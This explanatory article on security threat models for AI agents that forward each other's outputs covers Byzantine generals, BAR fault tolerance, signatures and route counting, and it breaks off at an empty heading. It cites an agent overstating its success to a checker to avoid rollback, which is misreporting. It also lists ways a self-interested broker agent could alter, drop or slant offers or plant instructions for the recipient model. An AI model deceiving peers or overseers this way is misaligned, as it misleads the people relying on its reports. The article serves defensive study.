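# Threat models for AI agents that forward each other's outputs

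## How agents forward each other's outputs, and what a threat model states

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching, writing files or sending messages, and the software around the model carries them out. Organisations increasingly run several agents together, and an agent often acts on a result that another agent passed along, without seeing the original. The agent that produces a message is the source, the agent that passes it on is the relay, and the agent that acts on it is the recipient. The relay can change, omit or invent what it forwards. The recipient sees only the delivered version and usually has no direct way to tell whether it matches what the source produced.

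Researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, have dealt with unreliable participants for more than four decades. They usually assume either that a misbehaving participant may do anything or that it pursues its own interest. This choice matters because a defence designed for one assumption can fail under the other, or use far more resources than necessary.

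Much of this work on AI agents is now called multi-agent security. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, introduced the term in 2023, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published an overview of multi-agent risks in early 2025. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, proposed multi-agent security as a distinct field with its own research agenda; a revision with two dozen contributors followed in 2026. Their central argument is that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. They add that the threat models in older work on Byzantine fault tolerance, which keeps a system correct while some participants behave arbitrarily, do not cover agents that communicate in free-form language. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, applied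 the agenda to practical guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software. The research agenda explicitly aims to anticipate attacks. It lists those that the structure of these systems permits, whether or not they have been observed in practice, so an attack's inclusion is not evidence that it is common.

### Forwarding arrangements

In a sequential pipeline, each agent passes its output to the next in an order the designer fixed in advance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, built a test version of the kind of system that firms use for access grants or payment schedules. An orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief. A relay carries the brief to two workers, which each propose settings for their half of the problem, and to a merger, which turns the proposals into one decision. Only the orchestrator reads the request. The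 other agents learn the user's requirements solely from the brief, so they cannot tell if a requirement is missing from it.

When an orchestrator uses subagents, outputs pass through a central agent instead of along a chain. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a deployed example, the Research feature of its Claude models. A lead agent splits a question into parts and starts subagents, typically three to five at a time, which search the web in parallel. Each subagent returns a condensed version of its findings to the lead agent, which combines them and passes the result to another agent that adds citations. This arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation, but it makes the lead agent depend on the subagents' reports. One experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) makes the orchestrator fully dependent by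 restricting it to its delegation tool, so that its only evidence is the output of a weaker subagent.

Peer networks have no hub. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, contrasts subagents, which return their results to the caller, with agent teams, whose members share a task list and message each other directly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version, in which a company's human resources, finance and IT departments each run a long-lived agent and the agents exchange information where their work overlaps. Even with direct messaging, an agent that learns something from one peer and repeats it to another becomes a relay for that message, though nobody gave it that role.

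In the last arrangement, a broker connects agents from different companies, and the recipient knows least about the agent in the middle. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for such links, treats the agent on the other end as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller gets a card describing the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios in which no common authority vouches for identities, each company keeps its own logs, and an agent may withhold or manipulate information to favour its owner. These scenarios are hypothetical, but conflicts of interest between companies are common.

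Common ownership weakens that conflict but doesn't remove it. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an agent that overstates its success to a checking agent because an honest report would trigger a rollback and lower its own performance score. Both agents belong to the same system, and nobody has hacked either of them.

### How an AI relay differs from a router

A network router also sits between sender and receiver. It reads the address on a packet, adjusts some delivery information and forwards the contents unchanged. If the contents have changed on arrival, something has broken or someone has interfered.

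A language model relay reads the message and writes a new one. It may quote a passage word for word, but by default it summarises, reorders and rephrases, and often this is its task. Anthropic's research system uses subagents largely for compression. Each explores its part of the question in its own context window (the text a model can take in at once) and gives the lead agent a summary. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt list the "refiner", which modifies what other agents produced, among the standard agent roles. Chen and colleagues give their relay a benign mode in which it shortens every brief to at most 120 words, to imitate the software that trims long contexts in real deployments. Designers who want an exact copy have to arrange for one. Anthropic recommends that subagents save code and reports to a file system and pass only a reference through the lead agent, to avoid a "game of telephone".

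A difference between a relay's input and output therefore proves very little. Two honest relays will word the same message differently, and a dishonest relay can pass off tampering as rewording, so a designer has to specify which features of a message must survive. Chen and colleagues require that no final decision violate any requirement in the original request, however the wording changed along the way. Code can check this because their requirements are constraints on numerical settings. A price in a quotation is about as easy to check, but nobody has a comparable test for whether the gist of a forty-page research digest has survived.

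The Byzantine assumption covers AI agents, since a participant that may do anything may also send false messages in fluent English. Byzantine fault tolerance is hard to apply to these agents because classical protocols compare copies and expect those from honest participants to match, but the outputs of honest language models often differ.

A message can also change the behavior of the agent that forwards it. A language model may take a sentence inside a forwarded document as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection, whereas a router does not obey the contents of a packet. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts tampering in older systems, which concerned the integrity of the protocol, with tampering between language model agents, which targets the meaning of a message and can make a malicious instruction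 look like a legitimate task.

### A broker with a commission

For example, suppose a sourcing agent collects two offers for a buyer that differ only in price, X at 100 and Y at 110. A broker's agent is told to forward both to the buyer's agent, which will pick one. The broker earns a commission of 10 if the buyer takes Y and nothing if the buyer takes X. A buyer who sees both offers unaltered will take X because it is cheaper.

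Any departure from the prescribed forwarding is a deviation. The broker's agent has plenty to choose from:

- It can drop X, so that Y arrives as the only offer.
- It can alter a price, raising X to 115 or lowering Y to 95.
- It can invent a defect in X, or a third offer at 140 that makes Y look cheap.
- It can delay X until the offer has expired.
- It can replay an old quotation from a month when X cost 120.
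- It can equivocate, which means telling different recipients different things: the buyer's purchasing agent hears that X costs 115, while the buyer's accounting agent hears 100.
- It can keep every figure correct and call Y "the safer choice", or leave out that X carries the same warranty.
- It can add a line addressed to the buyer's model, such as an instruction to skip the price comparison.

These differ in how easy they are to detect. A buyer who chooses Y discovers a false price for Y when the invoice arrives, but may never discover a false price for X, having no further dealings with its seller. The slanted description contains no false statement that a checker could flag.

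The commission in the example is plausible. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (2026) observes that AI agents often trade over platforms with their own revenue interests, and models a seller and an intermediary who each maximise their own revenue. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) looks at the conflict from the buyer's side. It argues that an assistant serving buyers should not also sell for a merchant on commission, as the broker's agent in the example does, and that merchants who want a salesman should deploy a separate agent whose commercial role is disclosed.

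### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies what must be protected, who may misbehave, what they can do and know, what they want, and how many of them there are. Without one, the claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning.

The properties to protect are usually some mix of confidentiality (only the right parties see the message), integrity (nobody alters it undetected) and availability (it arrives when needed). In the broker example, the main concern is integrity, meaning that the buyer's agent should make the same choice it would have made from the original offers. A broker that delays X until it expires attacks availability, and one that tells the seller of Y how much the buyer can afford breaches confidentiality without changing either offer.

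Capabilities are what the attacker can do. Security researchers often start from the Dolev-Yao model, in which the attacker controls the network and can intercept, modify, replay and inject messages. *AgentRFC* (2026) extends it for agent protocols by adding prompt injection, forged claims about what an agent can do, and delegated powers passed on beyond their original scope. The limits on these capabilities deserve as much care. Chen and colleagues let their hostile relay rewrite a requirement, relax a threshold or delete an exception, but it holds no signing key. They also assume that nobody has compromised the orchestrator or the surrounding code, and their results hold within those limits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues would add the attacker's position in the network of agents, since a relay that handles every offer can do more harm than one of five subagents.

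A threat model can easily omit what an agent knows. The broker's agent knows both prices and its own commission. Whether it lies may depend on whether it also knows that the buyer sometimes phones the seller of X, and on which deals.

An attacker may want to sabotage the system or earn a commission, or may have no goal. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues separate harm that a human operator intended from harm that emerges from what a model learned, and they allow for mixed cases. The damage can look identical, but a hostile operator calls for tighter access controls, while a model that learned harmful behavior calls for a redesigned reward.

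The number of misbehaving agents determines how much redundancy a defender needs. One dishonest broker among three independent brokers is less serious than three dishonest ones. Security practice assumes the worst case, in which all compromised participants act together as one attacker.

A threat model must also state where a message can go wrong. At the source, the sourcing agent may misread X's price as 120, and a faithful broker then delivers a false price. At the relay, the broker's agent may do anything on the list above, or simply write a careless summary. On the channel, an outsider may intercept the message between two agents. Encryption such as TLS, which protects web traffic, secures the channel but ends at the relay, which has to decrypt the message to read it. The A2A protocol doesn't close this gap. According to Chen and colleagues, it allows signatures on an agent's descriptive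 card but defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves. At the recipient, the buyer's agent may get both offers intact and still choose Y, perhaps because it followed an instruction in some other document to treat price as a minor matter. Recipients are also a weak safeguard against earlier failures, since, as Reid and colleagues warn, a language model agent typically accepts a flawed input from a peer without the sanity check a human colleague might make.

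The buyer sees a purchase at 110 in all four cases, but a defence usually covers only some of them. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a scheme that sends a message along several routes and compares what arrives. The scheme addresses untrusted intermediaries but explicitly does not protect against a compromised agent.

### Four kinds of relay

An arbitrary relay may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients, and the threat model assumes no motive. Such a relay is usually called Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them lie. Classical results show how many Byzantine participants a protocol can tolerate.

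A self-interested or rational relay departs from its instructions only when doing so raises its own payoff. The broker's agent fits this description if it would forward both offers correctly without the commission.

An altruistic relay follows its instructions even when departing from them would pay. It forwards X at 100 and forgoes the 10.

An honest but faulty relay tries to forward outputs faithfully but makes mistakes. It may lose X because its summary ran long, and researchers have measured such losses in language models with no attacker present.

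A single message is rarely enough to tell which kind of relay carried it. If X never arrives, the broker's agent may be arbitrary, self-interested or faulty. A hundred deals provide better evidence, because a relay that makes random mistakes should lose Y about as often as X, while one that drops offers to earn the commission loses only X. This test is imperfect because a language model's mistakes need not be random. A model that tends to drop the first item in a list will repeatedly lose X if the sourcing agent always puts the cheaper offer first.

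## Relays that may do anything

Under the arbitrary-fault model, a designer doesn't need to know which kind of relay carried a message, because the protocol has to work whatever the faulty participants do. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) treats equivocation, or sending conflicting messages to different recipients, as the worst case. Equivocation is hard to catch because each message looks fine on its own, and recipients can see the conflict only by comparing what they received.

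The model still makes assumptions about the links between participants. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) assumes that messages arrive intact over a direct link, that the recipient knows who sent them, and that the recipient notices when an expected message is missing. To notice this, the recipient needs a deadline, which requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronised clocks. A message that misses its deadline counts as never sent, so the protocol treats a broker who holds back offer X until it expires as having dropped it.

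The designer also has to assume an upper limit, t, on the number of faulty participants. Dolev explains why with a thought experiment. You receive a message from a participant z, but everyone else says they received something different. It looks as if z is faulty, but you and z may be the only honest participants, and asking the others more questions can't rule that out. You can't conclude anything without a limit on how many of them can be lying.

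### Three generals and one traitor

The problem came out of work at SRI International, a research institute in California, on computers that keep running when a component fails. Several processors may have to agree on the time or on a sensor reading, and a broken component can give each of them a different value. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) stated and solved the problem in terms of processors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) presented it as a story about generals. Lamport recalls in his notes on the later paper that he wanted a story because one had made Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem famous.

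In the story, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can also send messages to each other. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A protocol solves the problem if it meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

The commander is the source. Each lieutenant is both a recipient of the order and a relay, since he tells the others what he heard.

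No protocol works for a commander and two lieutenants if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has heard "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2. The commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages as before. He can't distinguish a lying commander from a lying relay, so he has to attack in this case as well. Lieutenant 2 has the same problem. He heard "retreat" from the commander and "he said attack" from Lieutenant 1, and for all he knows the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must retreat. The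 two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which breaks the condition that they obey the same order.

The buyer in the broker example can end up in the same position. If the broker tells the buyer's purchasing and accounting agents different prices for X, and the two agents compare the prices they heard, the purchasing agent learns that the prices differ but can't tell whether the broker equivocated or the accounting agent is misreporting what it heard.

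Pease and colleagues proved that the result holds even if the participants exchange messages forever. They constructed complete message histories in which an honest participant sees the same messages at every step, whichever of the others is faulty. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and advise them to distrust the informal version above, because plausible arguments about such protocols have often turned out to be wrong.

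Even approximate agreement is impossible among three generals when one is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. If they could do this despite the traitor, the commander could encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock. The lieutenants could then use the approximate protocol, plus one exchange of messages, to solve the original problem, which has no solution in this case.

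### Four generals, round by round

A third lieutenant makes one traitor tolerable. The protocol has two rounds:

1. The commander sends his order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received.

Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two relayed by the other lieutenants. He obeys the majority. If there is no majority, he retreats by default, and he also treats a missing message as "retreat".

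Suppose Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and whatever Lieutenant 3 chooses to say. Two of his three reports are correct, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 attacks for the same reason.

If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal. Say he orders the first two to attack and the third to retreat. The lieutenants then hold these reports:

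| Report received from | Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | attack | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 1 | – | attack | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | – | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | retreat | retreat | – |
| Majority | attack | attack | attack |

Lieutenant 3 attacks even though the commander told him to retreat. The lieutenants agree because honest relaying gives them all the same three reports and they apply the same rule. If the commander had sent three different orders, there would have been no majority and all three would have retreated.

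The protocol leads Lieutenant 1 to the right action but doesn't identify the traitor. He sees two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", which is also what he would see if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 3 were lying.

To handle more traitors, the protocol runs recursively. Each lieutenant passes on the order he received by acting as the commander in a smaller version of the protocol, designed for one fewer traitor. Handling t traitors takes t + 1 rounds and at least 3t + 1 generals in total, so two traitors require seven generals and three require ten.

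No protocol with fewer than 3t + 1 generals can cope with t traitors. Suppose a protocol let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then run it among themselves, each playing two of the six roles. One traitor among the three would control only two roles, which the protocol can handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. That is known to be impossible, and the same argument works for any t. According to Lamport's notes on the 1980 paper, engineers had generally assumed before it that three processors were enough to tolerate a faulty one.

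### What signatures change

These results assume what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose contents are entirely under the sender's control, so a lieutenant can attribute any statement to the commander. Now suppose the commander signs his orders, anyone can check a general's signature, and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed without detection.

If orders are signed, three generals can cope with one traitor. The commander signs his order and sends it to both lieutenants, and each forwards the signed order to the other. A lying lieutenant can't turn "attack" into "retreat", because he can't produce a retreat order with the commander's signature. He can only stay silent, which leaves his colleague with the genuine order. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, both lieutenants end up with both, and they apply the same fixed rule to choose between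 them. Without signatures, neither lieutenant could work out by discussion whether the commander or the other lieutenant had lied, but now both know that the commander is the traitor, since only he could have signed both orders.

With more traitors, each lieutenant adds his own signature before passing an order on, and the exchange runs for t + 1 rounds. Without the extra rounds, a treacherous commander could give a second order to an accomplice, who reveals it to one loyal lieutenant just before the end. But an order that first appears in the last of t + 1 rounds must carry the signatures of t lieutenants. Since the commander is one of the t traitors, at least one of those signatures belongs to a loyal lieutenant who has already sent the order to everyone else. The protocol works for any number of generals and traitors, although Lamport's notes give a minimum of 2t + 1 processors with signatures.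 This is probably because a computer built from redundant processors also takes a majority vote on their outputs, which needs an honest majority however the inputs were distributed.

Even when messages are signed, a faulty participant may still lie about its own value and refuse to pass on what it received, as Pease and colleagues note. It can also reuse a genuine signature, so Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers to signed messages. The buyer could then recognise an old quotation if the broker replayed it. Signing also requires the relay to forward exact text, which many language model relays don't do.

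The signature's required strength depends on the threat. Lamport and colleagues propose multiplying the message by a secret odd number to protect against random malfunctions, but protecting against a malicious participant requires real cryptography. Lamport later complained in his notes that engineers had missed this distinction and rejected signed protocols as needing too much computation, even though the faults they worried about were random.

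### Agreement and delivery

The Byzantine generals face a harder problem than a buyer who only needs an honest sourcing agent's offers to arrive unchanged. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2025) study delivery separately in *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks*, assuming that the source and recipient are honest and only the relays between them are suspect. The recipient must never accept a message as coming from the source unless the source sent it, and every message the source sends must eventually arrive. They describe broadcast with a possibly faulty sender as more demanding.

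Agreement is the right problem when several agents must act consistently and any of them, including the source, may be lying. Its main bound is on the number of participants, which must be at least 3t + 1 without signatures. Delivery depends instead on the number of routes between two particular agents, regardless of how many other agents the system contains.

Confusing unreliable relays with an unreliable source can waste resources or leave a threat unaddressed. A buyer who trusts the sourcing agent and worries about one dishonest broker doesn't need four agents voting on the price. But even perfect delivery doesn't protect against a bad source. If the sourcing agent misreads a price, every honest route will deliver the wrong price. If it deliberately quotes 100 to the purchasing agent and 115 to accounting, both figures will arrive intact.

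### How many routes delivery needs

Two routes are disjoint if they have no relay in common. If all the routes are disjoint, a faulty relay can corrupt at most one of them, so t faulty relays can corrupt at most t routes.

Without signatures, the source sends the same message over 2t + 1 disjoint routes. At least t + 1 copies arrive unchanged, and the recipient accepts a value once t + 1 copies agree on it. A false value can't reach this quorum because any t + 1 routes include at least one with only honest relays. If one of three brokers is dishonest, the buyer might hear prices of 100, 100 and 115 for X, and would accept 100.

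With only 2t routes, the recipient can face a tie it can't break. Suppose t copies give the price as 100 and t give it as 115. The source may have sent 100 and t faulty relays changed it to 115, or it may have sent 115 and t faulty relays changed it to 100. The recipient gets the same copies either way, so no rule gives the right answer in both cases.

Letting the recipient send questions back along the same routes doesn't break the tie. In *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited*, Desmedt and Wang (2018) cite a theorem by Franklin and Wright that, with 2t two-way routes, any protocol gets the message wrong with probability at least ½(1 − 1/F) in the worst case, where F is the number of possible messages. This bound is close to ½ for anything longer than a few characters.

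A recipient with fewer routes can still detect tampering. If t + 1 copies arrive over disjoint routes and all match, the message is genuine, since at least one route was honest. If they differ, the recipient knows something is wrong but may not know which copy to believe. For example, a buyer with two brokers, at most one of them dishonest, can refuse to buy when their reports conflict. This protects the buyer from a false price but lets the dishonest broker block any purchase.

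Signatures reduce the number of routes needed for delivery to t + 1, because at least one of those routes must be free of faulty relays and will deliver a copy with a valid signature. The recipient can discard any number of altered copies. *Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving BFT Consensus with Unknown Participants* (2024) notes that the recipient can accept the first valid copy without waiting for a second. With only t routes, faulty relays could block every copy, which signatures can't prevent.

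The counting fails if one relay can pass for several. A dishonest relay might send a hundred copies of a false price, each with an invented list of the agents that supposedly carried it. Dolev prevents this by having every honest relay add the name of the neighbour that handed it the message. The last faulty relay on a route then can't keep its name off the list, so all hundred copies name it and count as one route. His method works only if the list of members is known and neighbours can't disguise themselves, so an attacker who can register new agents at will would defeat it.

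### Dolev's connectivity result

Both problems arise together when some agents can't contact each other directly. In *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982), Dolev proved that agreement without signatures is possible exactly when the number of faulty participants, t, is less than a third of the total and less than half the network's connectivity. The connectivity, k, is the smallest number of participants whose removal disconnects the network. By Menger's theorem, every pair of participants has at least k disjoint routes between them. If t is less than half of k, each pair therefore has at least 2t + 1 disjoint routes, which is the number required for delivery.

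This is enough because messages sent over several routes can replace the missing direct links. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes how. Whenever the agreement protocol calls for a direct message between two participants, the sender transmits it along 2t + 1 disjoint routes and the recipient takes the majority value. The participants can then run the generals' protocol as if every pair were directly connected.

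A system can have enough agents to tolerate a fault but too few routes between them. Dolev gives an example with four processors in which every message between x and y must pass through u or w. Four processors can tolerate one fault when each can talk directly to all the others, but here agreement is impossible, even if x and y know that the faulty processor is u or w. The faulty processor can show x and y different values every time, and they have no other way to compare what they received.

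Common arrangements of AI agents do much worse. In a sequential pipeline, removing any agent in the middle cuts the chain, so the connectivity is one. The connectivity is also one when an orchestrator handles all communication between its subagents. Because half of that connectivity is less than one, neither arrangement can tolerate a single arbitrary relay without signatures, and adding more subagents doesn't change that. A peer network in which all agents can message each other directly avoids this problem.

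Signatures relax this requirement too. Lamport and colleagues show that with signed messages it is enough for the loyal generals to form a connected network among themselves. A connectivity of t + 1 ensures this, since removing t traitors then can't split the network. Bonomi and colleagues extend the delivery results to networks whose links appear and disappear over time. The thresholds are still more than 2t without signatures and more than t with them, but they now refer to the number of relays an attacker would have to control to cut every usable sequence of links. Checking this condition is NP-complete even when the full schedule of links is known, so no efficient general method is known.

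### What the guarantee costs

The main advantage of the arbitrary-fault model is that nobody has to guess why a relay misbehaves. The same protocol handles a broker seeking a commission, a model that followed an instruction hidden in a document, and a relay with a bug. It also handles faulty participants that cooperate. The signed protocol of Lamport and colleagues works even if faulty participants forge each other's signatures.

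The requirements rise quickly with t. The table lists them for the smallest group that can reach agreement without signatures, using the original protocol, along with the number of routes needed for delivery.

| Faulty participants (t) | Agents for agreement | Messages in the last round | Disjoint routes, unsigned | Disjoint routes, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 120 | 5 | 3 |
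| 3 | 10 | 3,024 | 7 | 4 |

Later protocols avoid the explosion in messages. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong gave versions in which the number of messages grows only polynomially. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than t + 1 rounds, whatever the participants send each other.

Some engineers accept this overhead. According to Lamport's notes, a former Boeing employee told him in 1997 that the company's passenger aircraft designers knew about the problem and built their systems accordingly. Lamport and colleagues thought the overhead was probably inherent. The only way they saw to reduce it was to assume something about how components fail, for example that a computer may stop responding but never gives a wrong answer.

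The fixed limit t is a different kind of drawback, because the guarantee ends as soon as more than t relays are dishonest. Suppose a buyer uses three brokers and plans for one dishonest one, but two of them earn a commission on Y. Both falsely report that X costs 115. Their matching reports meet the buyer's quorum, so it accepts that price with no sign that anything went wrong. The theorems assume a value of t but don't show how to choose it, which may be especially hard for AI agents that run on the same model.

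### The buyer with one broker

In the original example, a single broker stands between the sourcing agent and the buyer, so there is only one route between them. Without signatures, tolerating one relay that may do anything requires three routes.

Suppose the broker's agent reports X at 115 and Y at 110. The buyer should take X if it really costs 100 and the broker raised the price, but Y if the broker is honest and X really costs 115. The buyer's agent receives the same message either way. It can ask for confirmation or a copy of the original quotation, but the broker carries the questions and supplies the answers, and can answer exactly as an honest broker would if X cost 115. Whatever rule the buyer follows, it chooses wrongly in one of the two cases. A more capable model in the buyer's agent would not help, since the information it needs never arrives. Lamport and colleagues make the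 same point about a lieutenant who can only hear from his commander through traitors.

If the sourcing agent signs each offer, the broker can no longer raise X to 115, lower Y to 95 or invent an offer at 140. It can still forward Y and drop X. The sourcing agent can prevent this by signing both offers as one message, because removing X would then invalidate the signature. A broker that may do anything could still withhold the whole message, and the buyer would need a second, honest route to be sure of receiving it. A broker that acts only to earn the commission has no reason to withhold the message, because it earns nothing unless the buyer sees Y.

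## Relays that follow their own interest

A buyer who assumes that its only broker may do anything has no safe rule to follow. If the buyer can assume that the broker wants only its commission, the buyer can work out which lies to expect and perhaps make them unprofitable.

This assumption also helps where the arbitrary-fault model fails. Byzantine protocols require a limit on the number of faulty participants, but if every broker in a market earns a commission on Y, they all have the same reason to lie. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) raises this objection for services that computers with different owners run together, such as shared backup. It also warns that a protocol designed only for selfish participants may fail when a single one is broken.

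### Lying, tampering and shirking

Suppose the computers in a network have to elect one to run a heavy task. Each should report its true computing power, so that the most powerful one wins. The original code is correct, but the owners of powerful machines have changed it because they would rather keep those machines free for their own jobs, so the network keeps electing weaker ones. Shneidman and Parkes (2004), in *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, use this example to argue that rational manipulation is a distinct class of failure. Unlike a malfunction, it has a motive, so a designer can predict it and try to remove the motive. They call a specification faithful if no node (a computer in the network) would choose to deviate from it.

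They distinguish three ways in which a node's actions affect others:

- **Information revelation.** The node reports something about itself, such as its computing power. It may lie, but all its reports must fit a single false description, so telling different neighbours different things doesn't count.
- **Message passing.** The node passes on what another node sent, and may drop or change it.
- **Computation.** The node carries out part of a shared calculation. By cheating here it can produce outcomes that no lie about itself could have produced.

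Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, traditionally dealt only with the first. It assumed a trusted centre that receives messages directly from every participant and does all the calculating. Once messages travel through other participants, the designer has to show that no participant can gain from any combination of the three.

Brokers who understate their commission are lying about themselves, and brokers who raise the price in an offer they forward are tampering with a message. Brokers who compare offers and forward a recommendation are computing. Many language model relays compute in this sense, even if their designers think of them as passing messages, because a relay that writes a summary selects which facts the recipient gets.

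The simplest selfish deviation is to do less work. In *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, Marti, Giuli and colleagues (2000) studied wireless networks in which devices carry each other's packets, but some agree to forward packets and then don't. *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks* describes the selfish version, a node that sends its own traffic through the network while saving its own resources, such as a portable device's battery power. Marti and colleagues proposed a "watchdog" that identifies misbehaving nodes and a "pathrater" that helps route traffic around them. In simulations with 40% misbehaving nodes and moderate movement, the two together raised throughput by 17%, while routing overhead rose from 9% to 17% of transmissions. But routing around a selfish node also saves it the energy of forwarding packets, so it has an incentive to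 forward them only if the network would otherwise stop carrying its own.

Participants can also shirk when their job is to check something. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) analyses this problem in blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Several participants are supposed to verify a set of transactions before the group accepts it. Verification takes effort, so each is tempted to approve without checking and rely on the others. In the standard quorum protocol that the paper models, honest verification is almost never an equilibrium for selfish participants, while approving without checking is a stable one. A quorum may therefore approve transactions that nobody checked. Fines for visible deviations make honest verification an equilibrium that survives small changes in the number of selfish and Byzantine participants.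 If the protocol also injects deliberate errors, honest verification remains an equilibrium for any numbers of these participants up to set limits.

### The BAR model

Aiyer and colleagues put arbitrary and self-interested participants into one model, which they named BAR for its three classes, Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol exactly, even when it is against their interest. Rational nodes maximise a utility function that the designer knows. Their utility rises with benefits such as access to other people's storage, and falls with bandwidth use, computing time and the threat of fines. All other nodes are Byzantine. This class includes nodes that pursue some unknown goal, such as harming other users, and nodes that are merely misconfigured, so an honest but faulty relay belongs to it.

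A rational node in this model needs a long-term reason to take part, and it follows the protocol if deviating would be no better for it. If the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no node can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs, all rational nodes follow it. The model classifies nodes that collude as Byzantine rather than rational.

To choose an action, a rational node has to consider what the Byzantine nodes might do. The model gives it no probabilities for this. Instead, the node assumes that the maximum number of Byzantine nodes, t, are present and will act in whatever way leaves it worst off. Reynouard and colleagues write this as a formula, in which node i chooses the strategy s_i that achieves

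max over s_i of [ min over s_F of u_i(s_i, s_F, s_rest) ].

Here u_i is the node's payoff, s_F is the joint behaviour of the Byzantine nodes, and s_rest is what everyone else does in equilibrium.

They illustrate the calculation with employees who can connect to either of two servers. The slow server always gives a payoff of 1. The fast one gives each user 2, but if too many people connect, it crashes and gives them 0. Suppose the fast server can take ten people and one employee is Byzantine. If ten rational employees use it, the Byzantine one can join them and crash it, so each of the ten expects 0. With nine, the server works even if the Byzantine employee joins. Nine rational employees therefore use the fast server and the rest use the slow one, even though the tenth place may stay empty.

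This pessimism makes small threats effective. In the backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built, nodes take turns proposing commands, and a proposer needs replies from almost all the others. If a node skips even one required message to another, the other will ignore it. The first node must also assume that t Byzantine nodes will ignore it, which could leave it too few replies and shut it out of the service, so it sends every message. A node that estimated realistic odds might decide that skipping one was safe, so the deterrent depends on the assumption that nodes will not risk losing a service worth far more to them than the resources they put into it.

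The model defines two standards for a protocol. An incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant protocol keeps its guarantees and makes following it exactly the best choice for every rational node. A BAR-tolerant protocol only has to keep its guarantees whatever the rational nodes do, so they may skip steps that the guarantees don't depend on. Every protocol that meets the first standard also meets the second.

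In the broker example, paying the broker the same amount whichever offer wins removes its reason to deviate, as the stricter standard requires. Alternatively, the sourcing agent could sign both offers as one message, and the buyer's agent could be programmed to discard everything unsigned. The broker would still have a reason to deviate and might add a line calling Y "the safer choice", but the protocol would still work because that line would never reach the model that makes the decision.

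To show that obedience is a best response, Aiyer and colleagues go through every message in their protocol. They show that a node gains nothing by omitting it, changing it, sending it early or late, or sending something extra. Different temptations required different remedies:

- A node that signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data has in effect signed a confession. Anyone can verify the two messages, and the group expels the node.
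- Silence leaves no such proof, because a third party can't tell whether the accused ignored a request or the accuser never sent it. The group therefore jointly plays the part of a witness, which passes on requests and certifies when no answer came.
- Sometimes a node may send either a long message or a short notice that it timed out waiting. The designers lengthened the notice to match the longest possible message, so a false one saves no bandwidth.

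The proposer of a command also has a conflict of interest. It benefits if the group adopts its proposal, even one that came too late, so the protocol excludes the proposer from the steps that settle a late proposal. This requires one extra node, raising the minimum from the usual 3t + 1 to 3t + 2. The finished system could back up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes and recover the data if three of them failed. It relied on a trusted authority to control membership, because an expelled node could otherwise return under a new name.

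### The broker's payoffs

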